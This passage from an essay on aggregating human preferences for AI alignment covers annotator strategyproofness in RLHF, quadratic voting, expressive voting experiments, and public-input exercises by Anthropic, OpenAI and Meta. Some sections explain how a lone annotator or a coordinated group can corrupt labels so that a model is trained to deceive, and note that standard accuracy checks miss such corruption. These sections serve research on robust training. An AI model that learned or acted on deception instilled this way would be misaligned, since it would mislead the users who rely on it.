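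Now suppose the tenth annotator labels as if footnotes had a weight of 20. In the data, this annotator almost always picks the footnoted reply. The average weight on footnotes rises to 2, and the deceptive reply scores −0.8 + 2 = 1.2. So the developer trains the model to deceive, which nine of the ten annotators oppose.

Full protection against misreporting can leave a group of k annotators with only 1/k of the best average benefit. The proof treats each training problem as an election. Results in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite family then imply that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed outcomes. Suppose there are ten annotators and the method follows the first. Reply A is worth 1 to that annotator and nothing to the others. Reply B is worth 1 to each of the others and slightly less than 1 to the first. The method picks A, for an average benefit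 of 0.1, when B would have given almost 1. With 40 annotators, about as many as InstructGPT had, the average benefit would be 0.025. A method that chooses between two fixed outcomes does just as badly when both are worthless. These are worst cases, and annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness, which they get by applying the median rule to the weights. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each annotator's weights separately as those that make that person's labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE). It then forms a region around each estimate containing the weights that are still plausible given the data. It takes the median weight on each feature across annotators for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians. Finally, it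 scores each candidate model by the least favourable of these medians and picks the model with the best score. This pessimism guards against choosing a model that looks good only because there is little data about it.

In the footnotes example, nine annotators give footnotes a weight of 0 and one gives them 20, so the median is 0. The median weight on honesty is 1. With enough data to estimate these weights well, the algorithm chooses the candid reply. As with the strictness scale, an extreme report has no more influence than a mild one on the same side of the median.

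The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Benefits must be weighted sums of features that the developer already knows. The developer must also be able to set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, at any level within its range. The footnotes example breaks this assumption, since only the deceptive reply has footnotes, so the median gives a good answer there without any guarantee. The diagnosis case may break it as well, if the assistant can't be fully candid and fully comforting in the same reply. And each annotator's comparisons must reveal their weights on all the features, which the researchers call coverage. Under these assumptions, with high probability, no annotator can gain more by misreporting than:

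constant × coverage factor × √[ (d + log(k/δ)) / n ]

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The coverage factor is larger when the comparisons are less informative. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the limit.

The loss to the group has a similar limit with two parts. The first shrinks as more annotators join, because the median settles close to the mean in a large group. When opinion is lopsided, however, the median may not approach the mean. In the Pell Grant example, the median user gives the information a weight of −1 while the mean is +1.2, however many users take part. The second part grows in proportion to the number of annotators and shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, the number of comparisons each annotator makes. A developer who doubles the annotators therefore needs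 about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second part from growing.

### RLHF as a random annotator

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring result about ordinary RLHF. They also assume that benefits are weighted sums of known features, but they set aside the difficulty of estimating the weights. They summarise a model by its *impact*, which lists the average shift its choices cause in each feature across all the questions it will face. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Choosing a model then means choosing a point in a space of possible impacts, where the standard tools of welfare economics apply.

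One family of strategyproof methods here is *voting by issues*. People in effect vote on each question the model will face, and more votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it. Only the direction of each preference counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating. A special case is *random dictatorship*, in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude this method because it is random. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, since a single model that varies its answers can give each person the same average benefit as random dictatorship would, or come as close as the developer likes.

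Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, has the same effect as answering each question by sampling an annotator and copying their choice. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If annotators always choose the reply they prefer, the method is also strategyproof. In the running example, the 60–40 split gives a score difference of 0.41, and a model that follows those odds helps the family 60% of the time. A disapprover can lower that figure only by labelling "decline" as better, which is her honest answer. However, an annotator who sometimes wavers can gain a little by always picking the reply they lean towards.

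This result is compatible with the finding about the Borda count because the two describe different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two replies at a time, picking each with the probability that the scores imply. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a developer who trains the model to give the highest-scoring of many replies. Such a model would always give the winning reply in the table, so a small change in the labels could switch its answer completely. How much an annotator can gain by lying therefore depends partly on how strongly a company trains its model towards the top score.

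Random dictatorship can also be bad for the group. The loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people feel very strongly and most people weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and the losses were limited. Still, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies came out worse off than if the model had answered at random. The researchers show how to guarantee each person a minimum benefit, which lowers the average benefit. But the minimum and the average both depend on how strongly people say they feel, so people again have a reason to exaggerate.

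Voting issue by issue is an attractive way to choose written principles, since each principle is a separate yes-or-no question. The condition for this to be strategyproof, according to Stanford's chapter, is that a voter's preference on one issue does not depend on the result of another. A voter might accept "keep a family's secrets" only if another principle forbids lying. If she expects the second to fail, she may vote against the first even though she would like both adopted.

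### Quadratic voting

The methods that resist manipulation do so largely by ignoring how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting lets people express this by buying any number of votes on a yes-or-no question. Each extra vote costs more than the last, because v votes cost v² in total, so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why the price should be quadratic. Suppose getting her way is worth u to a voter, and each extra vote has a probability p of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth p × u to her. Its cost rises steadily, and at v votes the next small fraction of a vote costs 2v per unit. She should keep buying until the two are equal:

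2v = p × u, so v = p × u / 2

If everyone has the same p, each person buys votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose 60 people approve of helping the family and 40 disapprove, but those who disapprove care twice as much. An ordinary vote goes 60 to 40 in favour. Under quadratic voting, each disapprover buys two votes for every one an approver buys, so the disapprovers win 80 to 60, which matches the total strength of feeling on each side. With a cubic price, each disapprover would buy only √2 times as many votes as an approver, and their side would lose by about 57 to 60. Lalley and Weyl note in *Quadratic voting* that only a quadratic price makes the cost of the next vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought.

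Quadratic voting isn't strategyproof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on p and therefore on what other people do. Lalley and Weyl show that p is not exactly the same for everyone in equilibrium. When one side is clearly ahead, most people buy very few votes, so someone with extreme views on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group contains such a person falls roughly in inverse proportion to its size. Lalley and Weyl prove that the share of benefit lost to wrong decisions approaches zero as the group grows.

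Beliefs about p can still distort the result if people are unsure how popular each side is. In the running example, suppose everyone cares equally. The vote is likely to be close only if the true approval figure is 60%. Each disapprover gives that figure an 80% chance and each approver gives it 40%, so a disapprover buys two votes for every one an approver buys. With 60 approvers and 40 disapprovers, the disapprovers win by 80 votes to 60, although they are the minority and care no more than the approvers.

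Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, found the same tilt towards the side that people expect to lose. In the examples he studied, the loss never exceeded 5%, on a scale where 100% means getting every decision wrong. The loss in the running example is 20%. The majority's net advantage is 20 people in every 100 if approval is 60%, and 80 if it is 90%. Quadratic voting gets only the first case wrong, so it loses 20 of the combined 100. A simple majority vote would get both cases right.

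Collusion is a more familiar weakness, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most concerning one. Ten votes cost one person 100, but ten people can buy one vote each for a total of 10. Weyl estimated that as few as three to seven people with extreme views could distort a referendum the size of California's if nobody expected them to collude. To do so without any member having a reason to break the agreement, the group would need nearly 100 people. He derived these figures by approximation rather than full proof.

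People can also collude by trading support. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyses a scheme that Optimism, a blockchain project, uses to fund other projects. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and each cares about a different project. Alone, each can give their own project 10 votes. The analysis shows that they do better if each puts 50 credits towards each project. Each project then gets about 7.1 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in all, which is √2 times as many as before.

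If votes cost real money, richer people can also buy more of them for the same strength of conviction. The usual remedy is to give everyone an equal budget of credits that have no other use. But if the diagnosis is the only question on the ballot, people have no reason to save their credits, so everyone buys the same number of votes and the result is the same as in an ordinary vote. When people can spend credits on several questions, their choices show only how much they care about each question compared with the others. Someone who cares deeply about all of them looks the same as someone who cares a little about all of them. Georgescu and colleagues also prove that when more than two options compete, with or without a fixed budget, voters can gain by putting more votes on another option than on their favourite, much like the disapprover in the Borda example.

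### Whether annotators would bother

All these results assume that people know enough to manipulate the outcome and care enough to try. Contractors who label replies for a living may never use the finished model. They usually don't see other people's labels and may not know how the developer combines them. Their main concern may be keeping the job, and if the employer screens for agreement with its own staff, as Coyne describes, they have a reason to guess what the employer wants rather than to steer the model. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategy. They also cite work from 2023 in which changing a model's output substantially took coordinated action by around 10% of evaluators.

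A single annotator can do harm in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example because the method estimates each person's weights separately and lets one of those weights be very large. When a developer pools all the labels, one annotator among hundreds controls only a small share of them. In the experiments in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. That suggests an isolated liar has little effect on the model as a whole, though a few annotators may supply most of the labels on a narrow subject such as hidden diagnoses and so have more influence there.

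The reply is weaker when a developer invites the public to decide contested questions. People who volunteer may care a great deal about the result, and a campaign group can tell its members how to vote. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, it takes only 100 people to make up 10% of the vote. A developer that wants the public to accept the outcome also has good reason to publish the voting rule, which would-be manipulators need to know. Conitzer and colleagues note that people can have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know the rule or how others will vote, but that a developer often can't guarantee this ignorance.

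The usual checks might not reveal a coordinated campaign. In Wu's experiments, the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy barely changed even when corrupted labels halved the signal.

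## How people vote on moral questions in practice

People who aren't trying to manipulate a vote may still vote for something they don't want to happen. One vote among thousands almost never changes the result, so a voter can support whichever option feels or sounds right with little risk of causing it to win. Economists call this *expressive voting*. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared it to cheering for a sports team, which fans do to show loyalty rather than to help the team win.

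### Why a moral vote can be cheap

Suppose a man's mother is dying and he would like the assistant to help him hide it from her. Losing that help would be as bad for him as losing $100, and voting for honesty would give him satisfaction worth $1. If the decision were his alone, he would vote to allow the help. In the vote of 101 people described earlier, a man who approves of helping puts his chance of deciding the result at about 0.4%. His expected loss from voting for honesty is then 0.004 × $100, or 40 cents. This is less than the $1 of satisfaction, so he votes for honesty even though he wants the help.

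In general, let c be what the voter loses if the moral option wins, b the satisfaction of voting for it and p the chance that one vote decides the result. The voter supports the moral option if:

b > p × c, or equivalently p < b / c

For this man the threshold is 1%. Thresholds vary with how much people stand to lose and how much they enjoy taking a stand. As the chance of being decisive falls, it drops below more people's thresholds, and nobody who already supported the moral option has a reason to switch. The theory therefore predicts that the share of moral votes will rise.

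The prediction depends on b staying the same while the expected cost shrinks. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager point out that if people cared only about the result, a tiny p would shrink all the benefits of voting in the same proportion, so material interest would still determine how people voted.

Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that someone who would refuse to give $100 to charity might vote for a $100 tax on everyone to fund the same cause. A majority could therefore pass the tax even if none of its members would have given the money on their own.

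A vote for honesty may still be sincere. The man may believe that hiding the diagnosis is wrong and want the help anyway, and in a large electorate he can vote on his moral judgment instead of his convenience. Or he may see nothing wrong with hiding it and vote for honesty because that makes him feel principled. Hillman (2009) describes this kind of benefit as confirming an identity, such as being socially responsible. He casts the same ballot in both cases, but the developer would want to count only the first as a moral judgment.

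People vote even when they cannot affect the result. In French presidential elections, some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland were public. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that this news cut turnout there by only about 11%. That shows why people turn out, but not whether they vote differently when they know their vote doesn't matter.

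### Experiments that vary the chance of being decisive

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) tested the prediction with 104 people in groups of 4 to 24. Some members had no vote and did better under option A, which gave the group more money in total and shared it more equally. The others earned more under option B, and could vote for either option for a small fee or abstain. The researchers picked one eligible voter at random and applied that person's choice to the whole group, which let them set the chance of being decisive between 9% and 100%. Among those who voted, support for A rose as the chance of being decisive fell, although fewer than half chose A overall.

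Moses Shayo and Alon Harel tested much smaller chances of casting the deciding vote. They put 360 people into groups of six to decide how to divide $50. Four members of each group had money at stake. According to Tyran and Wagner, 29% of the members with money at stake voted for an equal split when their chance of being decisive was 24%, and 40% did when it was 0.01%. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be luck. Carelessness could also explain the rise, because people may stop paying attention when their vote hardly counts. To detect carelessness, Shayo and Harel added a third option that left the other members worse off without benefiting the voter. The two members of each group with no money at stake chose equality between 75% and 100% of the time, whatever their chance of being decisive.

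Tyran and Wagner also report a test with 459 people that found no effect of the chance of being decisive on people's choices. In groups of nine, each person started with $5, $10 or $15, and the question was whether to equalise everyone's holdings. Some groups took a majority vote. In the others, one randomly chosen person decided, while the rest stated a choice they knew would not count. About half of all choices favoured equalising. In another experiment, groups of five voted on taking money from two rich members to give to a poor one. Rich members who thought their vote would be decisive were no less likely to support this than those who thought it wouldn't.

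Tyran and Wagner surveyed nine experiments and count two as clear support for the theory, three as weak support and four as no support. They think differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Enlarging a group lowers each member's influence, but it also raises the total that a yes vote would give away. Picking one voter at random to decide fixes each voter's odds of determining the outcome, but unlike an election, it makes the chosen person fully responsible for it. It also draws attention to a probability that ordinary voters may never think about.

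### Following the expected majority

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, found a different pattern. He gave each of 220 students about $10 and had them vote on whether to donate the money to charity. In one version, everyone had to donate if the proposal passed. In the other, only those who had voted yes had to donate, so a yes vote could cost the voter money even when it did not change the outcome. He also varied the share of yes votes needed to pass the proposal, from 1% to 99%, and asked students how they expected the others to vote.

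Students who all had to donate if the proposal passed tended to vote yes more often when they expected more of the others to approve it. Tyran and Wagner call this bandwagon voting and suggest that these voters care about being on the winning side. The low-cost theory predicts instead that students would be most willing to vote yes when they expected the result to be far from the threshold in either direction.

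The correlation doesn't prove that anyone conformed. In the running example, people who approve expect 78% approval and people who disapprove expect 66%, because each uses their own view as evidence about what others think. A researcher would therefore find that people who expected more approval were more likely to approve, even if everyone voted sincerely.

To separate conformity from this effect, researchers have to vary what voters are told about how others voted. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert gave 418 people different information about approval rates in earlier votes on similar donations. Tyran and Wagner report that participants were more likely to vote for charities that were popular with others, for charities they considered important, and for any donation when they thought their vote was unlikely to matter. This is better evidence that other people's votes influence voters. But a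 voter who knows little about a charity may reasonably treat its popularity as a sign that it does good work, which is different from wanting to win.

Two more recent papers are closer to the original prediction. *Counting on my vote not counting* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which a committee decided whether to make a charitable donation at a cost to all its members. Members voted for the donation more often when the committee was larger or needed more yes votes to approve it, both of which make a single vote less likely to be decisive. In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) ran three experiments with 1,983 people, who decided either alone or in a referendum whether to take money from a charity. They tested whether sharing responsibility makes voters more selfish and found no evidence that it does; if anything, people were slightly less selfish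 when they voted.

### When the reward is certain and the harm is shared

Groups can also make people behave worse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy laboratory mouse. In one condition, each person decided the fate of one mouse. In the other, groups of eight people simultaneously decided the fate of eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. Significantly more people took the money in the group condition. At least one person in every group took it, so all the mice in that condition died. Participants learned afterwards that the mice had been bred for research and that the laboratory would have killed them all anyway. The researchers found the same effect when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer.

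This seems to contradict the expressive-voting experiments, but the incentives are reversed. In Tullock's vote on a charity tax, the voter enjoys the moral gesture for certain and pays for it only if the vote is decisive. In the mouse experiment, the participant receives the €10 for certain, and refusing it saves the mice only if everyone else refuses too. If saving the mice is worth m to the participant, the comparison is:

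take the money if €10 > p × m

In this case, a lower chance of being decisive (p) makes people more likely to choose selfishly. Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive were indeed more likely to take the money.

Both situations can arise when a developer consults the public. Participants who receive the same fee whatever they answer lose almost nothing by voting for a strict rule. But if a participant earns a bonus for giving a particular answer, the bonus is certain and the effect on the AI is remote, so the mouse experiment is the better guide to how people will vote.

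### A vote with thousands of participants

Suppose the developer puts the question about the diagnosis to 1,001 people online. If 60% of the population approves, the chance that the other 1,000 voters tie is about 1 in 29 billion. The man with the dying mother would then expect to lose less than a millionth of a cent by voting for honesty. Even if the population were evenly split, the chance of a tie would be only about 2.5%.

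At these odds, the theory predicts that almost anyone who would enjoy taking a moral stand will do so. The experiments suggest a smaller effect, and perhaps none. If voting online moved opinion by 11 percentage points, as in Shayo and Harel's experiment, support for helping would fall from 60% to 49% and helping would lose its majority. But the 11-point figure is the most favourable reading of an uncertain finding, and the participants were dividing money. Going from 1,000 voters to 100,000 would probably make little further difference, since p is already so low.

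A developer who wants moral judgments may welcome a vote in which self-interest counts for little, because someone who thinks deception is wrong but wants help with it will report what he thinks is right. But with so little at stake, he also has no reason to consider how a strict rule would affect families like his. The developer could ask people separately what the assistant should do for everyone and what they would want it to do for them. If the two answers differ, the developer at least knows there is a conflict.

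The evidence on bandwagon voting suggests hiding running totals until voting closes. This removes one influence on voters, though they can still guess what the majority thinks.

### Whether quadratic voting captures strength of feeling

The formula given earlier for quadratic voting assumed that people buy votes only to change the result. If each vote also brings an expressive benefit e, a voter should keep buying until 2v = p × u + e, where u is what winning is worth to them. So:

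v = (p × u + e) / 2

Suppose p, the chance that one more vote changes the result, is 1 in 10,000. One voter would gain $100 from winning and gets 10 cents of satisfaction from casting each vote. Another would gain only $10 but gets $1 of satisfaction from each vote. The second voter buys about nine times as many votes, although she has a tenth as much at stake. So in a large electorate, quadratic voting may measure how much people enjoy expressing a view more than how much they care about the result.

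Researchers have tried quadratic voting on real political questions. They recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked how they would vote on four propositions prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. One would have required voters' approval for public infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion. Another would have made teachers work for five years instead of two before getting tenure. Each person also divided 100 points among the four propositions to show how much each one mattered. The researchers then simulated thousands of elections by resampling the answers. Compared with majority voting, quadratic voting let minorities with strong feelings win more often and raised the average benefit as measured by the points. It also produced some minority victories that lowered the benefit.

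This shows that quadratic voting can work with realistic patterns of opinion. It is weaker evidence that the votes measure what people would give up to get their way, because the points were also only stated preferences, with no proposition at stake. Someone who puts 70 points on a proposition to make a statement can put most of their votes on it for the same reason, and the two measures will agree.

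### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral choices about AI came from the Moral Machine, a game-like website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or two young passengers. Each session had 13 dilemmas. By 2018 the site had recorded nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

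In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed using such choices to make decisions automatically. They took comparisons from 1.3 million visitors and estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as the number of people in danger and their ages. They then averaged the weights into a single model of the group. In a new dilemma, the system would choose the option this model scored highest. That option is meant to be the one the visitors would have elected if there had been time to ask them. The researchers presented the system as a proof of concept, not for use in cars.

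Visitors gained only entertainment and a results page that compared their choices with the average. They saw the page after finishing a session, so it could have affected their answers only if they played again. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young, male and educated. Their choices had no chance of deciding how any car would behave, and no manufacturer had promised to follow the results. An ethics commission appointed by the German government had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not discriminate by age in an unavoidable accident, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences the site recorded.

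### The public constitution

Huang and colleagues' experiment, a collaboration between Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, went further because the votes shaped a trained model. A survey company recruited the 1,002 participants to resemble the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They voted on a platform called Polis, which shows one statement at a time. There were hundreds of statements and participants cast about 38 votes each, so most people never voted on most of the statements. Anyone without a view could pass instead of inventing one.

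A statement entered the constitution only if the agreement rates of the two groups, multiplied together, reached about 0.72, which worked against any statement that divided people. Suppose 60% of each group agreed that an assistant may help a family hide a diagnosis. That statement would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and fail, and the opposite statement, with 40% agreement in each group, would fail with 0.16. But a general statement that the AI should always be honest might get 95% agreement in both groups and pass with 0.90. Under the resulting constitution, the assistant would have to refuse to help the family, although most participants would have allowed it.

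Expressive voting would make this more likely. Agreeing that an AI should be honest, fair or kind feels good and requires no sacrifice, while the drawbacks of these principles appear only in particular cases. The vote could still be sincere, since people can believe in honesty and also make exceptions, but on the platform they voted only on the principle.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained a model on each constitution, and the two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, such as age and disability. On contentious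 subjects, it tended to reframe the issue positively, where the other model might refuse to answer. This comparison can't show which principle caused which difference, or whether the participants would have preferred the public's model in use.

Participants could read others' statements, which gave them some idea of what people like them thought. They had little to gain from any particular answer, since this was a survey and the model was for research. Anthropic had not committed to using the result in its products, though it later added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024.

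### OpenAI's public-input exercise

In its 2025 collective alignment exercise, OpenAI asked people to judge specific replies instead of general principles. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each. OpenAI had generated three of the four to represent different realistic opinions on how to answer. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good reply. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

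Seeing a specific reply makes it harder for participants to endorse a principle that sounds good without noticing what follows from it. A participant who values honesty would see what an honest answer to the family looks like and could decide it is too cold. But participants still judged each case in isolation. In OpenAI's example, someone could approve of erotica without having to consider children's safety.

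OpenAI's Model Spec and the participants' rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company tried two ways to turn these disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and tested whether applying the revised Spec produced rankings closer to the participants' own. The automatic method could handle far more responses but missed things the researcher noticed, such as participants wanting the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

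Participants ranked the replies by their own preferences. They had no vote on the finished proposals, so they could influence the Spec only through OpenAI's interpretation of their answers. Staff then weighed each proposal against the company's safety policy, its existing product plans and risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were least likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-priority rules.

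OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies that the company ran with about 1,000 people, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. According to *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project has since run an international survey on AI agents, alongside a forum where members of the public discuss the subject for several companies.

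In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used its participants' answers as evidence and kept the authority for itself. If it had promised to adopt the majority's choice, a single participant would have had hardly any more reason to answer carefully, because one ranking among thousands would still almost never have changed the result. The promise would have mattered more to an organised group, which could have changed the result that OpenAI then had to act on.

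## Deliberative polls and pressure to agree

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer the same questions twice, before and after they read about the subject, discuss it in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026).

Fishkin was responding to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance, the idea that people have little reason to study a question when their own vote or answer is unlikely to matter. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a paper from Fishkin's research group, a deliberative poll is meant to show what the whole public would think if it could consider the question under good conditions. Meta and other technology companies have used the method to ask how AI should behave.

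### The procedure

The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, and everyone in it fills in a questionnaire. Those who will deliberate then receive briefing materials that set out each proposal with arguments for and against it. Advisers check the materials for balance and accuracy.

The participants next meet in groups of about ten. A moderator keeps order and makes sure the group covers both sides, but offers no opinion. The group does not vote or try to agree on a position. Its members together choose questions for a panel of experts with competing views, and all the groups meet to hear the answers. Discussions and expert sessions alternate, usually over a weekend. At the end, each participant fills in the original questionnaire again in private.

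A control group answers both questionnaires but receives no briefing and joins no discussion. Its members may change their minds because of the news, or because the first questionnaire made them think. The organisers subtract that change from the participants' change:

net shift = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Most of the polls about AI took place on a Stanford-built video platform that moderates discussions automatically. It gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts people who have said nothing and intervenes when someone is rude. Participants make some decisions themselves, such as whether they have discussed a proposal enough to move on.

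### What the procedure rewards

Nobody scores the answers, and any fee for attending doesn't depend on what a participant says, so the rewards are social. In the running example, the woman who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis may have to say so to someone whose father is dying. She can earn the group's approval by softening her objection, or avoid voicing it by saying little.

She may also want to give reasons that the others will accept. Suppose she thinks lying is a sin but expects a mostly secular group to dismiss that. She might argue instead that patients who know the truth can put their affairs in order. That is a good argument, but if the group refutes it, she may appear to have lost the debate even though her objection never depended on it.

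The private questionnaire is meant to remove the pressure to agree. A participant can go along with her group for two days and then write down what she thinks without anyone in the group knowing. But privacy helps only if she has kept her own view. If nine confident people have made her doubt it, she will sincerely report the doubt. Psychologists distinguish this kind of private acceptance, which lasts after the audience leaves, from public compliance.

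A citizens' assembly puts more pressure on dissenters than a deliberative poll does, because its members have to approve recommendations together and anyone who holds out delays the rest. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

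One incentive to misreport survives the private questionnaire. Organisers often report average ratings, so a participant can still gain by exaggerating.

### Meta's 2023 forum

Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums. The one in October 2023 asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, of whom about 5,500 were interested in taking part; 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 served as controls. The participants met in 166 groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

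The table gives the net shifts on the 36 proposals that the researchers compared with the control groups.

| Country | Participants | Controls | Proposals with a significant net shift | Largest net shift in average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 7 | −1.15 for using past conversations without informing the user |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 8 | +1.01 for drawing mainly on sources from the user's national organisations |
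| Spain | 414 | 272 | 11 | +0.99 for using past conversations if users are informed and can delete them |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 4 | −0.60 for using past conversations without informing the user |

That makes 30 significant shifts in 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level, so deliberation probably changed some opinions, but the researchers detected no effect on most proposals. They may also have overstated the significance of some shifts, because they treated participants as independent in their tests even though members of each group spent a weekend hearing the same arguments from one another.

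Comparing participants with the control groups changed the findings. German participants' average rating for accepting chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user being informed fell by 0.69. But the rating of Germans who had not deliberated also fell, by 0.50, and the difference of 0.19 was not significant.

Even the net figures need careful interpretation, because the participants and controls may have been different kinds of people. About 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed their part. In Germany, the two groups already disagreed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, including the one with the largest German shift. On that proposal, participants began 0.7 points below the controls and rose by about 0.5, while the controls fell by about 0.5, so roughly half of the measured effect came from the controls, who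 had not deliberated.

### Later polls about AI

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, asked how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should behave. It had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports 1,033 controls. Participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted to choose whether an agent remembers their habits, rather than have memory on by default.

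*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, reports that people became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive or that AI will reduce loneliness. In 2023, by contrast, agreement that chatbots would reduce loneliness rose in all four countries, most in Spain, by 10.6 percentage points. The forum also seems to have made people curious, as the share in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

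In November 2025, the Industry-Wide Forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Its industry partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to protect privacy or ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

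Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national poll on AI rules that the lab had run a month earlier. The poll concerned a Colorado law on systems that make predictions about people, for example in hiring, healthcare and housing. It had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The Colorado sample gives only a rough picture of the state. If half of the 52 participants support a rule, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

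The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run a forum with Meta on AI-powered wearable devices, with 300 participants from the United States and 250 from India (*AI Wearables*).

### What the sponsors did with the results

Before its 2023 forum, Meta wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that it hoped the forum would "help inform our own modeling infrastructure". In a later account, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the results influenced product design by guiding notifications that tell users what an AI is doing, shaping the approach to chatbot memory, and helping a team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents.

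Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if people know about it. After deliberating, 74% to 84% of participants agreed, depending on the country. But 67% to 78% had agreed beforehand, so an ordinary survey would have supported the same decision. Deliberation shifted opinion more on using past conversations without informing people. Opposition rose from 36% to 52% among American participants and from 43% to 57% among Brazilians.

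In 2025 Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said it would hold calls to tell participants from every past forum (*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Meta's pages on the 2024 and 2025 forums, updated in March 2026, list what participants thought but name no product that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the Industry-Wide Forum had underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which Cohere already counted among its priorities.

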